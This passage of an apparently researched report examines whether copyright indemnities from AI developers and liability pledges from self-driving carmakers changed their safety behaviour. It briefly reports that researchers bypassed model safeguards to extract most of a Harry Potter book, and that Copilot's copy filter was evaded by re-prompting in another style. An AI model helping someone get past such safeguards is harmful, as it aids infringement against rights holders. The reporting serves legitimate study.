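Making the manufacturer pay may not fix this. It gives users even less reason to make an effort. The manufacturer has a reason to improve accuracy, but also a reason to hold it down, because users make less effort as the AI gets better and the manufacturer pays for some of the resulting mistakes. Obidzinski and Oytana show that sharing the liability can still be better than leaving it all with the user, depending on how much users overestimate the AI's accuracy and whether they also overestimate improvements in it.

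Developers can also change how much the user has to do. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, whose makers may give the AI too much autonomy. They find that liability above the actual harm can reduce this excess autonomy and benefit society, even if it discourages some research and development. An indemnity never exceeds the actual harm, so it would do less to limit autonomy.

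### Whether people check less when someone else pays

These models assume that users respond to money. A direct test would give people the same AI, tell a random half that somebody else will pay for mistakes, and count how often each group checks the AI's answers. A brief search found no such experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong, and none varied who would pay for mistakes.

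The closest evidence comes from experiments that made people accountable for their performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested how well 52 students could tell friends from enemies in a simulation. Students with a 60% reliable decision aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared among students made accountable.

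The evidence is therefore mixed, and accountability isn't the same as liability. Explaining a mistake to an experimenter is unpleasant but costs no money. A customer with an indemnity won't pay for the mistake but may still have to explain it to its boss or clients.

People may also check too little for reasons unrelated to money. In Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students did a flight simulation, half of them with a monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Yet the students with the aid thought it was only about 81% reliable at reporting events, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it, which is hard to explain if carelessness comes from excessive trust.

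In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. If users already check little, an indemnity may not reduce their checking much further.

Making answers easier to check may work better than changing who pays for mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, while citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers because users can verify them more easily. In the earlier example, if the developer cut the cost of the user's check from 1 to 0.5, an 80–20 split of the loss would be enough for both sides to take care. A developer that gives an indemnity has a reason to build tools that make checking easier, since it saves money whenever a user catches a mistake.

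### Which customers value the cover most

An indemnity may also attract customers who were already risky. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can raise a developer's costs even if nobody becomes less careful.

Suppose half of a developer's customers write internal memos and each expects claims of $100 a year, while the other half illustrate children's books and each expects $1,900. If the developer sells an optional indemnity at the average of $1,000, the memo writers decline it and the illustrators buy it. The developer loses $900 on each illustrator and has to raise the price to $1,900.

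Large developers avoid this by including the indemnity in the price of a business plan, so that low-risk customers can't opt out. But the memo writers then subsidize the illustrators, and a competitor could win over the memo writers with a cheaper product that has no indemnity, much as sellers do in Choi and Spier's model. Coricelli and Luini describe another response, from work by the economist Winand Emons, in which sellers can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, so they offer warranties that end before the product wears out.

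Conditions on an indemnity help with adverse selection as well as moral hazard. A customer who wants pictures of famous cartoon characters won't want a filter that blocks them, so requiring the filter for coverage excludes some of the riskiest users without the developer having to identify them.

Adverse selection also lets the developer reduce claims without making the model safer. If a few kinds of customer account for most of the expected cost, excluding their uses from the indemnity may be cheaper than training the model to copy less. OpenAI's refusal to cover synthetic voices reduces claims in this way.

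## What the copyright indemnities have changed

By late 2026, the large developers had been giving copyright indemnities for about three years, long enough that the promises could have changed how they build models. An indemnity gives a developer more reason to prevent copying only if the developer expects to pay claims, and so far developers seem to have paid very little.

### Claims and payments so far

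There is no public record of a developer paying a judgment or settlement for a customer over AI output, or of a customer asking a developer to take over such a case. Rights holders have rarely sued business customers. The clearest example of such a suit is Alcon's against Tesla over the *Blade Runner 2049* image, and nothing public suggests that an AI developer is paying for Tesla's defence.

The lack of a public record doesn't prove that there have been no claims, because customers usually report claims to their supplier privately and many disputes end before anyone goes to court. In its accounts for the quarter ending 29 May 2026, Adobe (2026) acknowledges that customers make claims under its intellectual property indemnities "from time to time". It says the costs have not been significant, but that it can't estimate the most these indemnities might cost.

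Adobe's statement covers everything it sells, and the company used much the same wording years before Firefly existed. "Not significant" could also describe large payments at a company that earned $1.7 billion that quarter. Adobe could have paid for 34 lawsuits like the one over the study guides, at $500,000 each, with about 1% of that profit.

Rights holders were mostly suing developers when the indemnities began, as Insurance Journal noted in October 2023. They had good reason to, since a publisher that sues the education company can recover money for ten books, while one that sues the developer can try to recover money for every book in the training data.

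### Lawsuits against the developers

The largest known payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz, would pay for 3,000 lawsuits like the one over the study guides. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. According to the administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, of about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026.

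None of this money was for anything Claude wrote, and Anthropic would have owed it even if it had never indemnified a customer.

The main US case about output also involves Anthropic. Universal and other music publishers sued it in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports the publishers' claim that Claude reproduced the lyrics on request, along with distorted versions and AI-written substitutes. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and she had not ruled by 24 October 2026. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing that month she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

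The publishers' second suit against Anthropic, over sheet music and songbooks, is for $3 billion, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims in early November but allowed the publishers to amend them.

One judge in New York is handling a group of copyright cases against OpenAI, including the New York Times's. OpenAI's side has asked him to rule in its favour without a trial, and his decision is pending. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief opposing the request. It argues that developers can now license training data in a well-developed market, which would make it harder to call unlicensed training fair use.

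Developers have also won some cases. On 16 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims that an AI coding model had removed copyright information from programmers' code, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). But Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research startup, lost an appeal over training its AI on another company's editorial work. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning soon in pending AI cases.

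One of Anthropic's legal arguments could make its indemnity more expensive. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in dispute. If courts accept this, rights holders will have more reason to sue users, including the business customers Anthropic has promised to defend. Anthropic could still refuse to defend a customer who asked for the lyrics to a famous song, because that customer should have foreseen the infringement.

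A Munich court took the opposite view in November 2025, holding that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT repeated German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. If other courts agree, most lawsuits will still be against developers, and output indemnities will stay cheap.

### Licensed training data

A model can't reproduce from memory a picture that wasn't in its training data. Licensing the data therefore removes one source of accidental copying and the risk of a lawsuit over how the developer got the data. A user can still get an infringing image by describing a famous character in detail or uploading a picture of one.

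Adobe released a test version of Firefly in March 2023 and announced the indemnity in June, so it had already chosen its training data by then. Shutterstock launched an image generator in January 2023 and added an indemnity in July. The generator used a model from OpenAI, which had licensed some of its training images from Shutterstock. In September 2023 the photo agency Getty Images released a generator trained only on its own existing library of licensed pictures, with an indemnity from the first day. Getty must have chosen the data before it could sell the product.

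In these cases the licensed data made the indemnity affordable, rather than the indemnity leading the company to license data. However, Adobe may have planned the indemnity while still choosing the data, because it wanted to sell Firefly to cautious companies. That plan could have influenced its choice of data, but so could the wish to advertise a "commercially safe" product, with or without an indemnity.

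None of the three companies seems to have published a measurement of how much less often its model copies protected work. Licensed collections can also contain unexpected material. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some of them by its competitor Midjourney.

Developers of general-purpose text models didn't switch to fully licensed data after promising indemnities, but Anthropic changed how it obtained books. It announced its indemnity, which covers training data, in December 2023. Two months later, according to the 2025 ruling in Bartz, it hired a former Google book-scanning executive to find a new way to get books, and it then spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning print copies.

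The indemnity probably wasn't the reason. The music publishers had sued Anthropic four months earlier, and authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta over books. According to the ruling, legal concerns had made Anthropic less keen to train on pirated books. Rights holders who object to training would normally sue the developer, so Anthropic itself faced the main legal risk. Anthropic also kept the pirated copies it already had, which is what the $1.5 billion settlement was about.

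### Filters on output

A filter catches copied text before the user sees it, without changing the model. GitHub found in 2021 that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions contained code copied from its training data. It later gave a figure of about 1% for matches longer than roughly 150 characters. The two figures probably measure different things, so they don't show that copying increased.

GitHub's indemnity required a filter that withholds suggestions matching public code on GitHub. The company offered the indemnity and the filter in June 2022, and programmers didn't sue it until that November, so their lawsuit can't have caused the filter. GitHub may well have expected a lawsuit, though, since programmers had been complaining about copied code for a year.

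Microsoft's filter for text is the best evidence that an indemnity changed a product. Microsoft made its promise in September 2023, released a preview of the filter in November, and from December required Azure customers who generate text to use it. It made the filter generally available on 3 September 2024 (Shao 2024, *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*). The filter checks the model's output against an index of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web pages, and reports any match. The customer can then block or rewrite the passage.

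The order of events fits the idea that Microsoft built the filter to limit what its promise would cost. But such a filter probably takes more than two months to build, so Microsoft may have started before September. Shao attributes the filter to customers' fear of infringement claims, which is also the usual explanation for the indemnity. So Microsoft might have sold customers a filter even if it had never promised to pay for their lawsuits.

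According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company also improved the text filter during 2024 and previewed a similar one for code in its separate content-safety service. It began automated testing for copied lyrics, news, recipes and code. One AI plays a hostile user, another labels the replies, and Microsoft calculates the share that contain protected material. The report does not state how much copying these changes prevented.

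In the same year Microsoft also improved its filters for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, none of which its indemnity covers. There is therefore no sign that work on copyright took resources from work on other hazards, the way it did in the example with ten safety engineers. But because the other filters improved without an indemnity, the case that the indemnity caused the progress on copyright is weaker.

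A filter that blocks every exact match can still let through near-copies similar enough to infringe. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) and found that their model still produced close variants of its training data. They could also get around Copilot's filter by prompting for the same code in a different style.

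The music publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic replies that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. The lawsuit came in October 2023 and the indemnity in December, so even if the publishers are right, the indemnity could have contributed to the decision to add guardrails. But the lawsuit clearly led to the agreement that the judge approved in January 2025, in which Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails in place and apply them to new models.

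Filters also help developers defend themselves. The publishers argue that two earlier rulings in favour of AI training, in Bartz and in Kadrey v. Meta, don't apply to their case because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. A developer that keeps copied text away from users is in a better position to argue that its training was fair use, so developers would have a reason to build filters even if they gave no indemnities.

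### Memorisation in training

A developer can also train a model so that it memorises less. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so the simplest method is to delete the duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. When their models wrote without a prompt, more than 1% of the text was copied word for word from the training data. Removing the duplicates cut copying to about a tenth of that rate.

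This work came out a year before GitHub's indemnity and two years before most of the others. Lee and colleagues also found that models trained on deduplicated data needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. Developers therefore have a reason besides copyright to remove duplicates.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't help much with a famous novel, because people quote and discuss it all over the web. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to make four commercial models recite the first Harry Potter book, and measured how much of the text they recovered almost word for word:

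| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered | Did they need to bypass the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue, and it may have memorised far more than it output. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all been giving indemnities for more than a year when they released these models, and at least two of the three models could still reproduce most of a novel.

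One would expect this if developers respond to the claims they might have to pay under their indemnities. A business customer is unlikely to extract a whole novel by accident, and a customer who does it on purpose loses the indemnity. Memorised books can therefore cost a developer a great deal in its own lawsuits while adding little to the cost of indemnifying customers.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

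The dates rule out some explanations:

| Change | Date | Same company's indemnity | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed images for Firefly | By March 2023 | June 2023 | Adobe's own image library; demand from cautious customers |
| GitHub's code filter | June 2022 | June 2022 | Complaints from programmers |
| Microsoft's text filter | November 2023 | September 2023 | Customers' fears; lawsuits against Microsoft |
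| Anthropic's purchases of print books | From 2024 | December 2023 | Lawsuits against Anthropic and other developers |
| Research on removing duplicates | 2021 | None yet | Cheaper training |

Only two of these changes came after the company's own indemnity, and both have other good explanations. The strongest is the developer's liability for its own conduct. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits against itself to cost $300 million and lawsuits against its customers to cost $10 million, and a filter would prevent a tenth of both. Without an indemnity, the filter saves the developer $30 million. With one, it saves $31 million. The indemnity changes the decision only if the filter costs between $30 million and $31 million. These figures are invented, but the real gap between the two liabilities could easily be wider, since the known payments are $1.5 billion for claims against developers and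 nothing for claims against their customers.

There is also no good control group. The large developers introduced their indemnities within a few months of each other, while lawsuits against them were multiplying. Companies that offered no indemnity tend to be smaller, with less money for filters and less to lose in court, so if their models copied more, it would be hard to tell whether the lack of an indemnity was the reason.

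Above the Law's *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (2026) argues that a wave of lawsuits forced the people who write AI contracts to rethink their indemnities. If lawsuits lead developers both to offer better indemnities and to build better filters, the two will appear together even if neither affects the other.

Developers also made these promises when they had reason to expect few claims. A promise to cover a more expensive risk might change their behaviour more, so the copyright indemnities can't show that voluntary liability never works.

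On the present evidence, the indemnities may have hastened Microsoft's text filter and probably had almost no effect on how developers train their models.

### What would separate the explanations

Developers probably already have some of the data needed for a better answer. Microsoft could publish the share of test replies that contain protected text, measured with the same prompts before and after September 2023. A sudden drop just after the promise would be some evidence that the promise had an effect, but the lawsuits could also have caused it.

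Comparing two products from the same company would be better. Suppose a developer gives the same 10,000 test prompts to its business product, which has an indemnity, and to its free one, which doesn't:

| | Copied replies before the promise | Copied replies after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business product | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Free product | 100 | 60 | −40 |

Lawsuits against the developer give it a reason to fix both products, so they could explain the 40 fewer copied replies in each. The indemnity could explain the other 20 in the business product, but business customers might have demanded stricter filters even without the indemnity. Comparing ChatGPT Enterprise with ChatGPT Business would reduce this problem, because companies buy both but only Enterprise appears to come with the output indemnity.

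This method could also miss a real effect. If the indemnity led the developer to train a model that memorises less, and both products use that model, copying would fall equally in both and the comparison would show no effect. To detect the change, researchers would need internal documents, such as budgets or memos explaining why the company changed its training. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such documents, which is how the public learned why Anthropic started buying books.

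It would also help to know how many claims customers have submitted and how many the developers have refused or paid. If the large developers have received five claims in three years, the indemnities can't have given them much reason to prevent copying, but the indemnities may have mattered more than the public record suggests if the developers have privately settled several hundred.

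## Liability pledges by Volvo, Google and Mercedes

In October 2015, Volvo, Google and Mercedes said within days of each other that they would accept responsibility for mistakes made by their self-driving cars. Such mistakes can kill people, not just cost the developer money as infringement does. None of the three companies had a self-driving product on sale yet.

Volvo made the broadest pledge of the three companies. Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving* reports that its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised "full liability" whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, in a Washington speech asking for national rules on self-driving cars to replace the states' separate ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?* reports that Google and Mercedes told *60 Minutes*, off camera, that once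 their technology was commercially available, they would accept liability if it was at fault. It adds that none of the three companies was known to have signed anything binding.

Other carmakers declined to follow. *Volvo CEO* (Korosec, 2015) reports that Audi and General Motors (GM) said it was too early to take a position, and that Ford wouldn't reveal one.

Volvo soon narrowed its promise. *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* reports that Erik Coelingh, a senior Volvo engineer, said the company would accept liability for its mistakes in designing the brakes or writing the software, but would not pay if the customer misused the technology or another road user caused the crash. The article also quotes John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that the manufacturer "was already going to be squarely in the liability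 chain". US law already lets victims sue a manufacturer for careless design, a defect or failure to warn about a danger.

How much a pledge adds therefore depends on its wording. Suppose self-driving cars have 100 crashes. Other road users cause 60, customers' misuse causes 10, and the cars' own mistakes cause 30. Victims can prove a defect in 20 of those 30.

| What the carmaker has promised | Crashes it pays for |
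|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| To pay if someone proves that its technology was at fault | 20 |
| To pay for the car's mistakes, without proof of a defect | 30 |
| To pay for every crash in autonomous mode | 100 |

By Coelingh's explanation, Volvo would pay for at most 30 of the 100, not all of them as the headlines suggested. Google and Mercedes would pay for either 20 or 30, depending on how their condition is read. Victims would still benefit from not having to prove a defect, because the proof usually requires expensive experts and the manufacturer's own data.

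### Volvo's self-driving cars never arrived

Engineers grade automated driving by how much the driver still has to do. At Level 2 the driver must supervise. At Level 3 the car drives but may prompt the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no driver within set limits.

Volvo planned to test its promise in Drive Me, a project it announced in 2013. From 2017, ordinary customers would use 100 self-driving cars on about 50 kilometres of selected roads around Gothenburg, though not in snow at first. Anne-Catherine Thore Olsson, a Volvo director, told Sinclair that Volvo wouldn't accept any system that wasn't "good enough for us to take full responsibility" (*Volvo accepts autonomous fault*, 2016).

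*Volvo's Drive Me takes detour on road to full autonomy* (Automotive News Europe, 2017) reports that by December 2017 Volvo had changed its plan from 100 self-driving cars to 100 people taking part over four years. They would start with the same Level 2 system that any customer could buy. *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018), from the European road-safety group ETSC, reports that only two families had joined by January 2018. They would later try more advanced features on a test track, supervised by Volvo's engineers.

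Volvo's Level 4 car, due in 2021, didn't appear either. The company then turned to the electric EX90, which had a laser sensor, or lidar, on the roof. Ulrich explains in *Volvo's New Sensor Sweet* that when Volvo unveiled the car, it believed driving should be either supervised or unsupervised, and considered anything in between potentially unsafe. Volvo never delivered unsupervised driving in the EX90. It dropped its lidar supplier in November 2025, and the supplier filed for bankruptcy a month later.

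In July 2026, eleven years after promising to pay for its self-driving cars' crashes, Volvo confirmed that it had stopped developing the lidar features and was compensating owners because their cars couldn't drive themselves. Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026) puts the payment at about $1,900 a car in Norway, €1,500 in the Netherlands and C$2,000 in Canada. US owners got roughly $1,500 in extras such as charging credits.

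### Mercedes's Drive Pilot

Mercedes did sell a car that drivers could stop supervising. Its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was approved in Germany in December 2021 and went on sale there in May 2022, on the S-Class saloon and its electric counterpart, the EQS. It reached the United States in late 2023, but only in California and Nevada. InsideEVs' *Mercedes Is A Leader In Autonomy. You Just Haven't Seen It Yet* lists the American conditions, which for most drivers describe a traffic jam: daytime, clear weather, an approved highway with clear lane markings, moderate to heavy traffic, and a speed of 40 mph or less.

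Mercedes paused the rollout of Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class, InsideEVs reported. The company told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the US rules, which differ from state to state, and the system's value to customers. US buyers would get a supervised system instead.

| Mercedes system | Where | Top speed | Must the driver watch the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, 2022 | Mapped German motorways | 60 km/h (37 mph) | No |
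| Drive Pilot, 2023 | Approved highways in California and Nevada | 40 mph | No |
| Drive Pilot, 2025 | German motorways | 95 km/h (59 mph) | No |
| Hands-Free Highway Assist, due in spring 2027 | Approved US highways | 85 mph | Yes |
| Next Level 3 system, no firm date | Motorways | 130 km/h (81 mph) | No |

DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system that can change lanes and overtake by itself. Mercedes will let cars with this system steer themselves at more than twice Drive Pilot's maximum speed in the United States, provided the driver remains responsible.

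Mercedes managers have given different accounts of the future of Level 3. In June 2026 Georges Massing, who works on automated driving at the company, told Dickmann (2026) that Mercedes wasn't giving up on Level 3 and that customers had wanted the system to do more. In November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, suggested that Mercedes had entered the market too early. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026), which relays Burzer's interview with the magazine Road & Track, reports that Mercedes now plans to skip to Level 4 and will offer cars to private buyers no earlier than 2030.

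Mercedes doesn't seem to have published how many cars it has sold with Drive Pilot. Press reports based on California's vehicle records put the number of equipped cars there at 65 in April 2024. No claim against Mercedes over a crash while Drive Pilot was in use appears to have become public.

### What Mercedes agreed to pay for

Mercedes' pledge became famous in March 2022 through an article in Road & Track. If the car crashed while Drive Pilot was operating, the magazine wrote, "that's Mercedes' problem, not yours". Drive's *'Very significant': The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars*, an Australian report, treated this as an announcement that Mercedes had accepted legal responsibility. But Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a newsletter article, describes it as Road & Track's interpretation of what the executives had said. Its author has stopped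 citing Mercedes as a model.

Mercedes made a narrower pledge. The company would take the blame if a fault in Drive Pilot caused an accident, according to *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022). The driver would be responsible instead if they failed in their "duty of care", for instance by not taking over when prompted.

Under German law, the driver may look away but must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the conditions. Suppose that Drive Pilot requests a takeover because of heavy rain, and the driver goes on watching a film. The car slows to a stop in its lane and a van hits it. A pledge to pay for the system's faults would not settle who was to blame. Mercedes could argue that the driver ignored the request, and the driver could argue that the request should have come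 sooner.

Compulsory insurance already protects the owner of the van. In Germany a car's registered keeper is generally liable for the damage it does even if nobody was careless, and the keeper's insurer has to pay. If the damage comes to €40,000, the van's owner receives that sum from the insurer whether or not Mercedes has made a pledge. The insurer can then try to recover the money from Mercedes by proving that Drive Pilot was defective. A pledge would help the insurer if it made Mercedes settle without disputing the claim, and it might save the keeper from a higher premium.

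Mercedes didn't give drivers permission to look away, either. Fortune (2021) notes that German law already allowed this when the system was active.

### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

Tesla has sold far more automation than Volvo or Mercedes but has made far fewer promises about it. Its main system for private owners, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes on city streets and motorways, but is officially Level 2. According to TechYes, Tesla's terms make the car's owner liable, mostly because the driver must supervise. In November 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was promoting FSD as a way for older people to travel safely. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the fine print still required the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement to watch the road.

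Those terms bind the driver but not bystanders. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, but Tesla went to trial.

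In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The compensatory damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", but the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

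Tesla has appealed the judgment, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw it out. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, failing that, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla would then owe about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief supporting Tesla. A Florida bill that would have limited such liability in future cases died in committee in March.

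The jury put the victims' total losses at about $129 million and found Tesla a third to blame, making its share $42.6 million. Tesla's payment of $243 million would be 1.9 times the total losses and 5.7 times its share. Shavell's rule, which raises damages for injurers who often escape payment, can justify a multiple like this. The multiple would be about right if only one in six victims with a similar claim ever got paid, but nobody knows the real fraction. This was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California's state courts in 2023, and many other cases over its self-driving features had been settled or dismissed before trial.

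The verdict hasn't made Tesla visibly more cautious. Four months later Musk said that drivers using FSD could text, depending on the surrounding traffic. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) points out that Tesla didn't accept liability in return. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the most in any month, including four fatal ones. Such counts show how often the question of liability could arise, but not that the systems became more dangerous, because they include crashes that other people caused and tend to rise as more people use the systems.

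Tesla made a pledge similar to Google's and Mercedes's 2015 statements in February 2026, when Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee that Tesla would take liability if a software error occurred in its autonomous system, according to CEO Interviews. The pledge adds little to Tesla's liability for its driverless taxis, since legal experts had already told The Japan Times (2025) that running them would put liability for crashes squarely on the company.

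A promise to pay for software errors is also hard to enforce if only the company can tell whether an error occurred. Changing Lanes reports that Tesla redacted the descriptions of all 15 crashes it had reported from its taxi service, which no other major operator does. In the Benavides case, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs didn't exist.

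### Waymo pays because it owns the cars

Google's self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020. Waymo owns the cars and the software, and the passenger does none of the driving. When one of its cars causes a crash, there is hardly anyone else to blame, so Waymo or its insurer pays even without a pledge. Mercedes is known for accepting liability at 40 mph, but Massing told Dickmann that responsibility for liability and insurance will likewise pass to the operator when other companies run Level 4 robotaxis built on Mercedes cars.

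Insurance claims are a good measure of Waymo's safety because they leave out most harmless bumps and tend to reflect who was to blame. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers of private cars in the same areas. The figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles.

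| Third-party claims over 25.3 million miles | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent car models, many of which have automatic braking. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison has weaknesses. The human figures included motorways, which Waymo's service mostly avoided at the time, the two injury claims were still open, and one of the two partners had an interest in the result.

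Waymo bears nearly all of its losses and has few crashes, as the economic theory predicts. But the saving on claims is too small to explain why it has so few. If, to use invented figures, an injury claim costs $100,000 and a property claim $5,000, human drivers would have cost insurers about $3 million over those miles and Waymo about $245,000. By comparison, Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in 2024 alone. Even with a verdict the size of Tesla's, liability would be a small part of what a dangerous car could cost the company.

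A robotaxi company has more to fear from losing its permits than from paying compensation. In October 2023 a car from GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. This cost GM more than compensating the pedestrian would have.

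### Laws that name who pays

Britain no longer relies on carmakers' statements. When Volvo made its pledge, a lawyer told Out-Law News that liability in the UK depended on the circumstances of each accident and could fall on the driver, the manufacturer of the technology or the maker of a component. Parliament simplified this for victims in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may refuse or reduce cover for a policyholder who altered the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

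Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its car to count as self-driving must get it authorised, and the car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. The company is then responsible to the regulator for how the car drives, and can be fined or lose the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving, but must take over when the car issues a proper request. It is also an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. The government has been aiming to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

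Mercedes's pledge and the British system divide responsibility at almost the same point, the request for the driver to take over. But Mercedes could withdraw its 2022 pledge or dispute what it meant, whereas a British victim can claim from the insurer without relying on a company's statements.

Other places have settled parts of the question. Germany doubled the usual limits on a vehicle keeper's liability when an automated system causes an accident, and it requires the car to record whether the human or the system was driving. California requires companies that test or deploy autonomous vehicles to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These rules apply whether a company promised to pay or refused.

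### Delay and low cost as explanations

The pledges might have made companies safer by making them wait. Thore Olsson came close to saying so. Volvo had good reason to worry, because at 2015 exchange rates a single verdict like the one against Tesla would have taken about nine-tenths of its 2014 operating profit of 2.25 billion kronor.

When Volvo scaled back Drive Me, however, it gave other reasons. Marcus Rothoff, who ran the programme, told Automotive News Europe that sensors were improving too quickly to choose a set early, that the car's electrical architecture was harder than expected, and that Volvo had to find out what buyers would pay for. Companies without a pledge had much the same trouble:

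| Company | Position in October 2015 | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Full liability | 100 self-driving cars with customers from 2017 | No self-driving car on sale |
| Google | Liable if at fault | Commercial service by 2020 | Driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Mercedes | Liable if at fault | Automated driving for private buyers | Level 3 from 2022, paused in the US in 2026 |
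| Audi | Too early to say | Traffic-jam system for the next A8 | Dropped in 2020 |
| GM | Too early to say | Cars without steering wheels from 2019 | Robotaxi business closed |

BMW also postponed a Level 3 system in 2021, citing safety, as Fortune reported at the time. Five or six companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, but two of the three that made a pledge delivered something, and the two that declined to take a position abandoned their plans. Companies that were confident in their engineering may have been more willing to make the pledge, in which case the pledges were a result of that engineering rather than an influence on it.

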